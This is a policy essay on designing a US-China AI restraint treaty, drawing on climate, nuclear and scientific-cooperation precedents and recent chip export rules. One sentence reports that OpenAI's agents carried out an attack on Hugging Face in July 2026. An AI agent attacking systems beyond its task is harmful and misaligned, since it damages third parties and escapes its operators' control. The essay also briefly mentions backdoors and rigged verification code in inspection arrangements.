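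A per-person ceiling, as in the ozone treaty, would be worse for the United States. Ten million chips for 340 million Americans is about 29 per thousand people. At the same rate, China's 1.4 billion people would be allowed about 41 million.

A CFC plant built during the grace period had to close when it ended, but under a delayed training ban, a model trained on the last permitted day would keep working unless the agreement required its owner to delete it. Ten years is also a long time in AI. If a ten-year delay had begun when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it would still have about six years left.

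Differentiated duties are symbolic only if both powers accept the same limit on AI. The leading power could pay more of the inspection costs, report more often, or open its data centres to inspection first, without giving the trailing power any more chips.

### Who is responsible for the past?

Past emissions could justify present duties because carbon dioxide emitted a century ago still warms the planet. Old language models do not accumulate in the same way, so the United States could reasonably argue that American companies owe nothing for having trained GPT-3.

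A trailing power could still make a weaker case that the United States has contributed more to AI risk. American companies did most of the work to bring AI to its present level, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But Chinese companies have released capable models with weights that anyone can download, and those releases can't be recalled. A rule that assigned duties based on past contributions to AI risk would probably bind China as well, and exempt India and most of the developing world.

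"Respective capabilities" is easier to apply to AI because it depends only on what a state has now. In late 2025 American companies controlled nearly three quarters of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 15 percent. If duties were proportional to those shares, the United States would carry about five times as much as China, but China would still carry three times as much as all of Europe, which had 5 percent.

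Beijing may not want to plead weakness, since it already describes itself as a leading AI power. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), published by the state news site ECNS, calls China the world's second AI power and presents it as a supplier of public goods to developing countries. It warns of a "new historical injustice in AI", which resembles the climate argument, but it presents China as the country that will prevent the injustice, not as its victim.

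In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, although it would still call itself a developing country. China could present this concession as the act of a responsible major power. An AI agreement could similarly let China waive an exemption, but the gesture would have little value if the United States had never offered the exemption.

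A formula can set each country's obligations without labeling it developed or developing. UN members contribute to the regular budget mainly according to national income, and China now pays 20 percent of it, compared with 22 percent for the United States. This did not require reclassifying China as developed. An AI formula based on computing power could work the same way, though it would give each government a reason to hide chips from those counting them.

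### What the AI proposals would differentiate

The most direct proposal comes from China. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the climate principle by name, along with the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries. Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several foreign universities. Their report is not government policy, but it is close enough to official positions to be a useful guide to them.

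They complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs but have hardly any influence on decisions. Under their proposal, a country's duties would depend on its "development level, technological capacity, and governance foundation". The technologically leading developers would be responsible for assessing and governing the risks of frontier models, and affected parties would have a right to supervise them.

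These criteria give different answers for China, which has advanced technology and a strong regulatory state but much lower income per person than the United States. The proposal doesn't explain how to weigh them. Placing the main duty on developers instead of countries conveniently avoids this problem. China could accept strict duties for Alibaba without giving up its claim to be a developing country, and the US administration could tell the Senate that Chinese companies faced the same rules as American ones.

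The World Internet Conference goes beyond recognition and proposes special AI development funds, debt relief for governments that meet agreed targets, and a secure way to share algorithms, computing power and data so that countries that started late can catch up. It also proposes an emergency mechanism that could suspend dangerous research across borders, and mentions no exemption for developing countries. So the differentiation covers everyday compliance and aid more clearly than it covers the limits that matter most for restraint.

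Academic and UN texts mostly apply differentiated responsibilities to AI in a milder form. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) draws on the climate principle to argue that states with fewer means cannot implement the same norms as fully as other states. That argument supports lighter duties or more help for a poor country, but it would give China little reason to expect an exemption.

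One of two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 uses wording that resembles the climate principle but has a different meaning. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a resolution that China promoted, which calls on states to cooperate on building AI capacity, with an American one that also invites other stakeholders to contribute within their "respective roles and responsibilities". The American phrase distinguishes governments from companies and civil society, not rich countries from poor ones, and it does not recognise any country's historical responsibility.

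UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, suggests an AI hub modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which advises developing countries and helps them obtain technology. The hub would build skills, coordinate assistance and facilitate technology transfer, so its appeal would lie in the practical help it provided.

China's official position rests more on rights than on blame. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in 2023, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and asserts that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. Climate negotiators also combined a right to develop with a common goal, but under Kyoto they could let developing countries exercise that right without limiting their emissions. The United States would not accept an AI agreement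 that restrained only itself, so a right to develop AI would have to mean a right to the uses that remained legal.

### Equal duties, with access on the side

One counter-proposal would keep the help but drop the unequal duties. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, written for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) compares AI with banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on stricter standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. He would likewise apply binding rules only to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and also showed capabilities well beyond earlier systems. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold regularly.

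His rules would apply identically to American, Chinese, European and open models, which he thinks would make them negotiable between rivals. The burdens would still be unequal, because most countries have no systems above the threshold. A country would acquire duties by building a dangerous system rather than by appearing on a list, which would avoid the problem of South Korea growing rich while still classified as a developing country.

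Stauffacher argues that this does little to hold back a country's development, since nobody benefits from a catastrophe. That is probably true for a government that wants AI for hospitals and farms, but it is less convincing for one that wants to train frontier models itself. He acknowledges that this ambition can make a state less willing to accept outside limits.

He doesn't expect most states to join without access to AI, because the rules would look as if the leaders were "pulling up the ladder behind them". He recalls that the NPT promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and that many developing countries think this promise was never properly kept. Access would therefore have to be "real, funded, and early". He would help countries adapt open models to their own languages and needs, pool computing power by region, and pay for open models as public goods. The ozone fund also came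 early, before China and India had to close anything.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* includes cooperation on AI governance among the reasons for states with frontier companies to share the benefits. A leading power could share revenue or access to finished models without handing over the chips and weights needed to build them. Open models are harder to fit into a restraint agreement because the files a health ministry can use are also available to someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

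The Fudan University scholars Cai and Guan argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that inclusion for developing countries rests on "not seats at the table but capability provision", meaning the ability to evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and obtain computing power. The ability to evaluate models and regulate procurement would help a government control AI that others have built, and a leading power could pay for both without much risk. Computing power is harder to give away, because the recipient could use it to train its own models.

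China can already do all four, so an aid package aimed at poorer countries would offer it a role as a donor and perhaps some goodwill, but would not settle its terms with the United States. Those terms would need to be nearly equal for the Senate to approve them. If American data centres opened to inspectors six months before Chinese ones, Beijing could say the United States had acknowledged that the leader must go first, but senators who remembered Kyoto would want the treaty to include the Chinese date too.

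## Can joint research institutions give standing without passing on know-how?

Governments want places in good laboratories because a scientist who spends two years in one comes home with new skills. This is awkward for a leading power that wants to offer standing and keep its technology. Beijing would soon treat a joint AI institute as a hollow concession if Chinese researchers learned nothing there, but Washington would have given away capability if they learned how American companies train frontier models.

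How much a partner gains from a joint research institution depends on what it can see there, what it can take home and what it can decide. All three differ widely among the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, the ITER fusion experiment in France, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow and India's CIRUS reactor.

| Project | What partners could see | What they could take home | What they could decide |
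|---|---|---|---|
| IIASA | Open research on civilian problems | Published methods and personal contacts | Each Cold War bloc could block the council |
| ITER | The design and the results | Free research licences and experience of making parts | The largest decisions need every member's consent |
| Moscow centre | The funded projects and some of the institutes behind them | Research results and, for the scientists, wages | Donors chose what to fund, and Russia could refuse projects on its soil |
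| CIRUS | The whole reactor | Plutonium and trained staff | India ran it alone, under a promise of peaceful use |

### An institute for both blocs

President Lyndon Johnson's advisers conceived IIASA in 1966 as a way of "bridge-building" with the Soviet bloc. McDonald, who worked at the institute, tells its history in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (1998). He relied mostly on American documents, so his account is weaker on Soviet motives. The researchers were to study problems that all advanced economies had, such as pollution, traffic and the running of large enterprises. According to Monoskop, an online encyclopedia, the negotiators couldn't agree on the phrases "advanced societies" and "common problems", so they settled on "applied systems analysis".

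In Moscow in 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed orally that the director would be American and the council chair Soviet. Each would pay a third of a $3 million budget and the other members would split the rest, which came to $100,000 for each of the ten other founders. Under the draft charter of 1971, council decisions needed the support of three quarters of the founding members. Any four of the 12 founders could therefore block a decision, and five were from the Soviet bloc.

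The Soviet economy was much smaller than the American one, so Moscow was paying heavily for an equal place. It wanted the research too. Leading figures on both sides thought the Soviets could learn from the Americans about managing complex organisations. In 1970 Soviet negotiators hinted that they might require an exemption for the institute from the American embargo on computer exports. The Americans ignored the hint and the Soviets dropped it, which suggests that Moscow wanted IIASA even without the computers.

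Moscow also hoped to raise the standing of East Germany, which neither Washington nor Bonn recognised as a state. The negotiators solved this by making the institute non-governmental, with scientific academies and similar bodies as members. IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years* says that nobody was quite sure what "non-governmental" meant, since governments would still be paying. The American money passed through the National Academy of Sciences. But the distinction affected the choice of host. France lost its bid partly because its tax exemptions required a treaty between governments, which neither the United States nor West Germany would sign alongside an East German body. In the same way, an AI institute could include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and which Beijing would not accept as a state.

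Howard Raiffa, the first director, ran IIASA so that there was little to spy on. It did no confidential research, he kept no secret files, and he never locked his office. The institute also avoided sensitive subjects. Raiffa recalled in 1992 that Johnson had wanted the scientists to leave out military and space matters, and in 1974 the council rejected even a summer exercise on the Law of the Sea negotiations as too political.

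These precautions didn't protect IIASA's American funding. In 1981 a British magazine alleged that the institute's Soviet secretary had been involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, resigned and went home. The Reagan administration cut the institute's money, citing poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity, and later also national security and martial law in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. Because the membership was non-governmental, another American academy could take it over. In 1983 that academy raised $1.15 million, 57 percent of its dues, while the Soviet side paid $1.92 million.

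The Soviet Union nearly left too, because it disliked paying when the United States did not. Its chief negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, gathered party secretaries to lobby his new superior, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, soon to become the Soviet leader, that the country should stay. According to scilog's *Signing the charter for the foundation of IIASA in Vienna*, Gvishiani had unusual access because he was a former premier's son-in-law and held a high rank in the party. The White House resumed its support only around 1990, when the Soviet Union no longer seemed much of a threat.

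McDonald considers IIASA a success as a bridge between East and West, but he finds little evidence that its researchers' insights systematically reached policymakers in any member country. IIASA claims that one of its water studies from the 1980s still underlies water policy in several countries. It also built the computer model that European governments used to negotiate limits on sulphur emissions in 1994. Joint research can therefore help a restraint agreement when it studies what the agreement limits. IIASA survived because it stayed away from weapons, but this also meant that it could contribute nothing to arms control.

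### ITER shares everything and limits nothing

Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985. ITER, which grew out of that proposal, is meant to show that a machine can fuse hydrogen nuclei and get out much more heat than it puts in. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. The EU, as host, covers about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each, mostly by supplying components.

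China joined the negotiations in February 2003, at the same meeting where the United States returned after quitting the project in 1999. China was then well behind Europe, Japan and the United States in fusion research, but it took the same share of the costs as the Americans and a full seat on the council. The council must agree unanimously to appoint the director-general or change the cost shares.

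Members get a free licence to use knowledge from the project in their own public fusion research, but only for peaceful purposes. They also learn by making parts. Six of the seven made superconducting cable for ITER's main magnets because each wanted the industrial experience, although using one or two factories would have been simpler. China is now building a fusion machine in Hefei. It might have managed this without ITER, since an earlier Chinese machine began operating two months before the 2006 signing.

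ITER can't show whether recognition works without capability, because China received both. The other members risked little by sharing know-how, because the nuclear powers had declassified this type of fusion research in 1958 and nobody expected to sell the electricity for decades. ITER has not helped bring about any restraint agreement, but it has survived bad relations between its members. Russia kept delivering components after invading Ukraine in 2022.

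It is also nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on course to overtake it, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). A joint AI laboratory with similar delays would be obsolete by the time it opened.

### Donors and a recipient in Moscow

The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the Moscow centre, which opened in 1994. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would be less tempted to work for governments seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The donors eventually put more than $800 million into its projects, most of them in Russia.

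On paper Russia was an equal, with a seat on the governing board, which worked by consensus, and a veto over new projects on its territory. But the donors decided which proposals to pay for and could send people to the institutes to check how the money was spent. In this case the recipient, rather than the donors, worried about leaks, and Russian security officials disliked having foreigners in former weapons laboratories.

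By the late 2000s Russia was much richer, and its officials said the centre had done its job and that partnership should replace aid. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. The Russian parliament had never ratified the founding agreement.

The centre seems to have done some good in the meantime. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were less willing. The grants probably helped enforce the ban on spreading nuclear weapons, which Russia had already accepted, but they did not lead Russia to accept any new limit.

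Moscow paid its full share at IIASA and stayed even when the Americans stopped paying. But it left the centre, which had given it money, once it no longer needed the funding. The circumstances were too different for this comparison to prove much. Still, a government that wants recognition as an equal would presumably rather pay dues than receive grants, and China can easily afford half the cost of an AI institute.

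### How a research reactor fed a bomb

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor as development aid. Canada paid for the imported equipment and India for the local work, while the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor was named CIRUS after the three countries. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspector could check this because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist.

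The reactor started up near Bombay in 1960. It ran on natural uranium and turned some of it into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. India then built a plant on the same site to extract the plutonium, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified. American laboratories also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists between 1955 and 1974.

Canada saw the danger late. In October 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material in an explosion. India used it in one on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful, so it could claim to have kept its promise. Canada stopped its nuclear assistance, but it could not take back the CIRUS reactor, which India ran until the end of 2010, or what Indian engineers had learned. The gift of the reactor also had not brought India into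 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A promise to use a product only for permitted purposes is weak when the product would serve a forbidden purpose equally well. AI know-how is unusually easy to reuse in this way. Inspectors might confirm that a joint computing cluster ran only safety experiments, but its staff could use the training methods they learned there on any other cluster.

### What a "CERN for AI" would share

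Many proposals for a joint AI laboratory borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House traces CERN to scientists such as Niels Bohr, who lobbied governments after the Second World War to help rebuild European science. CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A laboratory that trained frontier models on those terms would be publishing the means to copy them, so a secure CERN for AI would have to give up a large part of what made CERN attractive.

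*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of joint laboratory: one that supplies computing power to any large AI project, one devoted to public goods such as medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. The first kind would transfer the most capability. Suppose the two powers in the earlier chip example, with 10 million and 3 million chips, built a cluster of a million more and split its time equally. The leader's computing power would rise by 5 percent and the follower's by almost 17 percent.

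The most ambitious plan comes from the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A single international facility would carry out all frontier training runs and share the models with members, under the supervision of a monitoring agency. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import enough chips to build up large amounts of computing power. China would gain standing, but also a great deal of capability through access to the best models. The plan would also end the independent frontier training that keeps American companies ahead.

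Other plans leave China out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership of American and allied developers, and says that admitting an adversary would carry an "unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft". It suggests the partnership could still share information with rivals and perhaps open its sites to inspection. Beijing could then inspect a laboratory it was not allowed to join, which would help with verification but would also keep reminding it of its lower status.

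European proposals have a different aim. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would leave control with European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and might later add lower tiers of membership that protect sensitive technology. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (CESAER, 2026), by Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, calls for a single centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. Giving China a place in a lower tier would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division into two classes, with Europeans in the upper one.

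No government has a detailed plan for a laboratory that includes both powers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who favours the CERN idea, says it has a low "policy readiness level". He thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a worked-out proposal that fits the incentives of companies and governments. I think he is too hopeful about this. IIASA's founders had strong political backing and a harmless subject, and still needed six years to set it up.

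### Which safety research can rivals share?

A narrower institution could avoid frontier training altogether. For each area of safety research that rivals might share, Bucknall and colleagues asked whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities in general or help the rival catch up. They also asked whether it would expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's infrastructure, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor.

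They applied these questions to four areas:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
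| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, such as how to define and report an AI incident. Verification means checking a claim a state has already made, for example about how much computing power it used in a training run. The parties can decide in advance what information the check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice its security systems, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification code that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing the second risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws.

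Evaluations are riskier because a tester has to get a model to perform at its best. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A joint team looking for such techniques would improve models while testing them. Tests of biological or cyber capabilities can also require secret expertise. Rivals could more safely compare how often their models produce false or biased statements.

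Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software, some of which is already public, to a joint computing cluster. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is unlikely to gain much advantage from a cluster undetected, because every partner can use it and watch the others. The arithmetic above suggests the follower would still gain proportionally more, even if nobody cheated.

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements, and left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rank the risks differently. For example, they might worry more about showing foreigners their chip stocks than about sharing test methods.

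The safest areas are also the ones where a trailing power would learn least about building AI, but joint work in them can still be useful. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Neither side learned how to build a better bomb, but each could check the other's instruments, and two years later the governments agreed on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Of the joint scientific work described here, the experiment did the most for an arms control agreement, and it didn't need a permanent laboratory.

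A joint AI research institute could bring American and Chinese engineers together to design and attack the devices that would monitor both countries' data centres. China would gain real influence because it could reject a device it did not trust. The United States would have to be careful with any device that depended on the inner workings of its best chips. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) also cites American and Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War as a reason to hold talks on AI risk.

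### Laws, suspicions and the work that exists

The nearest thing to a joint American-Chinese AI laboratory has been the research centre Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with influencing the industry worldwide. The centre's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The centre gave the United States a major discovery and China experienced people.

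Opening such a centre would be much harder today. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export, even inside the United States. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 barred Americans from joint ventures with Chinese partners to develop the largest AI models. When the two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and left out emerging technologies such as AI. China also requires security reviews before important data can leave the country and controls the export of some AI algorithms.

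Since 2011 Congress has also barred NASA and the White House science office from bilateral projects with China without special certification. China, which was shut out of the International Space Station, finished its own in 2022. Keeping a capable state out of a laboratory may deny it know-how for a while, but it also gives it a reason to build a rival one.

Suspicion now extends to using the other side's products. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems. The newspaper has an interest in making Washington look unreasonable, but it attributes the order to a US government notice. Unless the order exempts research, it could complicate joint tests in government laboratories.

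Most joint work is academic or unofficial. Bucknall and colleagues counted co-authored papers and found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought experts together on military AI since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that these meetings helped prepare the governments' first AI talks in 2024 and have since produced a report on the risks from terrorists and other non-state groups. At Wuzhen in November 2026, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs a UN telecommunications initiative, told the Global Times that Chinese and American firms could work with Europeans on rules for AI agents that deal with each other. Such rules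 would be among the safest things to share, by Bucknall and colleagues' ratings.

The governments' planned exchange on testing methods is much less than a joint laboratory. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation at all. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of September's summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes each side warier of helping the other.

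Joint testing would also be worth more to China than to the United States. Many leading Chinese models have downloadable weights, so American researchers can test them without permission. MacCarthy and Schonander cite one such evaluation, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese researchers cannot download the leading American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. If each government agreed to let the other's experts test its companies' best models, China would gain access it now lacks, but the agreement would add little to the testing Americans can already do.

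## How could these devices be combined in one AI restraint agreement?

A treaty needs a rule, someone to administer it and someone to check compliance, and negotiators can use each of these to grant a state standing or withhold it. They would therefore use several of the six devices at once, but some of them conflict. Drafting a treaty is the easiest way to see where.

Suppose the United States, China and thirty other states, including India, France, Japan and Brazil, agree to a seven-clause treaty that limits the largest training runs.

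1. *Limit.* No party may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP or allow one on its territory. The limit binds every party from the same day and lasts five years.
2. *Council.* The United States and China have permanent seats, and the other thirty states elect ten members for two years at a time. Changing the rules takes both permanent members and six of the ten others. An inspection goes ahead unless nine of the twelve vote to stop it.
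3. *Chair.* An American and a Chinese official chair the council jointly for two years, after which it elects a chair each year from the other thirty states. The chair sets the agenda and can require any government to answer a question in public within 30 days. While there are two co-chairs, either can do this alone.
4. *Founders.* States that ratify within a year write the inspection rules and agree the first budget. They get no extra votes later.
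5. *Scientific panel.* Fifteen experts, at most two from any country, estimate each year how much less computing power developers need for the same result. The limit falls to match unless the United States and China both object.
6. *Timetable.* American data centres open to inspectors first, Chinese ones three months later, and everyone else's within two years. The United States and China each pay 35 percent of the costs. Any party may leave with four months' notice.
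7. *Research centre.* American and Chinese co-directors run a laboratory in a third country that designs inspection devices and tries to defeat them. It trains no frontier models.

The limit is the upper figure in Stauffacher's proposal. At the speeds assumed earlier, a developer would need about 290,000 H100 chips running for 100 days to reach it. In the example where the United States owned 10 million chips and China 3 million, both could exceed the limit, so both would give something up on the first day. The United States could still do 34 maximum-size runs at once, and China ten.

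The five-year term follows *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limit. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set out when its restrictions should end altogether. An end date would also matter for rank, because the trailing power would not be accepting second place permanently.

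| Clause | Rank it confers | Cost to the United States | Capability it could pass on | Sign that the recipient finds it empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The same duty for all 32 parties | No larger runs | None directly, but followers gain time | China asks for equal numbers of chips as well |
| Council | China equals the United States, and ten others share in decisions | It cannot change the rules alone or block inspections alone | Secrets in inspection reports | Beijing takes disputes to leaders' summits instead |
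| Chair | China for two years, then one of the thirty | Public answers about its companies' failures | Little, if answers leave out technical detail | The Chinese co-chair stops asking questions |
| Founders | Early ratifiers, mostly middle powers | It shares the drafting | None | States wait for the finished rules before ratifying |
| Panel | China has as many experts as the United States | The limit can fall over its objection | Data on more efficient training methods | Governments commission rival estimates |
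| Timetable | China, as the power that need not go first | Three months of one-sided inspection | The layout and security of data centres | Beijing asks for a longer delay |
| Centre | China as co-designer of the inspections | It reveals some details of its chips | Knowledge of how those chips work | China leaves its posts unfilled |

The chair's power to demand answers comes closest to meeting the signalling condition, since it would burden an honest government much less than one that meant to hide accidents. The founders' clause would burden hardly anyone, so it would reveal very little about American intentions. The research centre would have little substance from the start if American export law stopped Chinese engineers from examining the chips they had come to test.

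### Where the clauses collide

The joint chair would please China but annoy many of the other parties. India and France would join as equals under the limit, yet two other countries would run the council. France's empty seat in Geneva is a warning that they might stay away. A chair that rotated every year among all 32 parties would be fair and would avoid the insult, but China would preside only once in 32 years, as often as the smallest member, which would hardly recognise it as a great power.

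The draft gives China the first two years and the others the rest. India could object that the first two years matter most, which is why the founders, rather than the co-chairs, write the inspection rules. The elected seats would cause a similar quarrel. With ten places for thirty states, each state would sit on the council a third of the time on average. India would probably ask for a permanent seat, and if it got one, Japan and France would ask why they had not.

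The MIRI draft treaty does much less for third countries. It would let the United States and China alone amend the agreement for every party. Other governments could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the two powers would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that a small council can change the rules faster.

The timetable weakens the promise of identical duties. The limit binds everyone at once, but for three months foreign inspectors could enter American data centres and not Chinese ones. A longer gap would honour China more but increase the risk to the United States. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. With a six-month gap, China could inspect American sites for two months, give notice, and leave on the day its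 own sites were due to open. With a three-month gap, if China gave notice after the Americans had opened their sites, it would have to open its own for at least a month.

A veto is the clearest proof that two powers are equals, but it also lets each of them protect itself from enforcement. In the MIRI draft, the American-Chinese council approves short-notice inspections and rules on violations only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by encouraging both countries to use their own intelligence services. If those services found a secret project, any party could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Milder steps such as sanctions should come first, except in an emergency. Still, a government that could not get an inspection would have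 to choose between imposing sanctions on a superpower and taking far more dangerous action, such as sabotage or a military strike.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it, and the nine-of-twelve rule copies this. The United States and China would still be equals, since neither could stop an inspection alone, but this is less flattering than each having a veto. No government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its rule is largely untested.

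The panel creates another conflict between equality and enforcement. Finke warns that governments may be less willing to join if an expert council can overrule their own view of the risk. A veto over each adjustment would reassure them, but it would let the limit weaken over time. If developers need only a third as much computing power each year for the same result, then after two years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁷ today. One government could therefore loosen the treaty ninefold by blocking every adjustment. To prevent this, the limit falls unless both powers object, a clause that Washington and Beijing would probably dislike equally.

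### What American chip policy would tell Beijing

China would also judge these clauses by what the United States did outside the treaty, above all on chip exports. On paper, American policy loosened in January 2026. The Commerce Department had been refusing nearly all sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one tier below the company's best, but it began to consider them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25 percent tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on shipments at half the volume sold to American customers.

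By May ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 of the chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Three unnamed people said in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

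Beijing then kept most of the chips out. According to Engadget, the companies held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to buy Chinese chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities. More buyers had American licences by July, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still found negligible deliveries. In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number. Each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

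In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so China was turning away enough capability to complete a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the draft treaty's limit, in 100 days.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips as well. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for 15,824 units by the MIRI draft's definition, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, which could complete a training run of about 2.6 ×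 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The draft treaty would let a Chinese company do a training run almost 400 times larger, but renting the chips for it would require American permission.

The rule also covers chips already abroad if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, and it adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It is not a complete ban. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that officials will review applications case by case, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the department dropped an earlier control on exporting model weights. Chinese companies can also train on Chinese chips.

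American officials were open about wanting to stay ahead. When President Trump refused in September to open American AI to China, he said the United States led by a year or more, according to CBS News. The day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, Reuters reported via AsiaOne. He added that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

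China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule ran counter to understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Foreign Ministry called it "economic coercion" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. In the same article, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, noted that the rule exempts some American companies and concluded that Washington also wanted to preserve its dominance.

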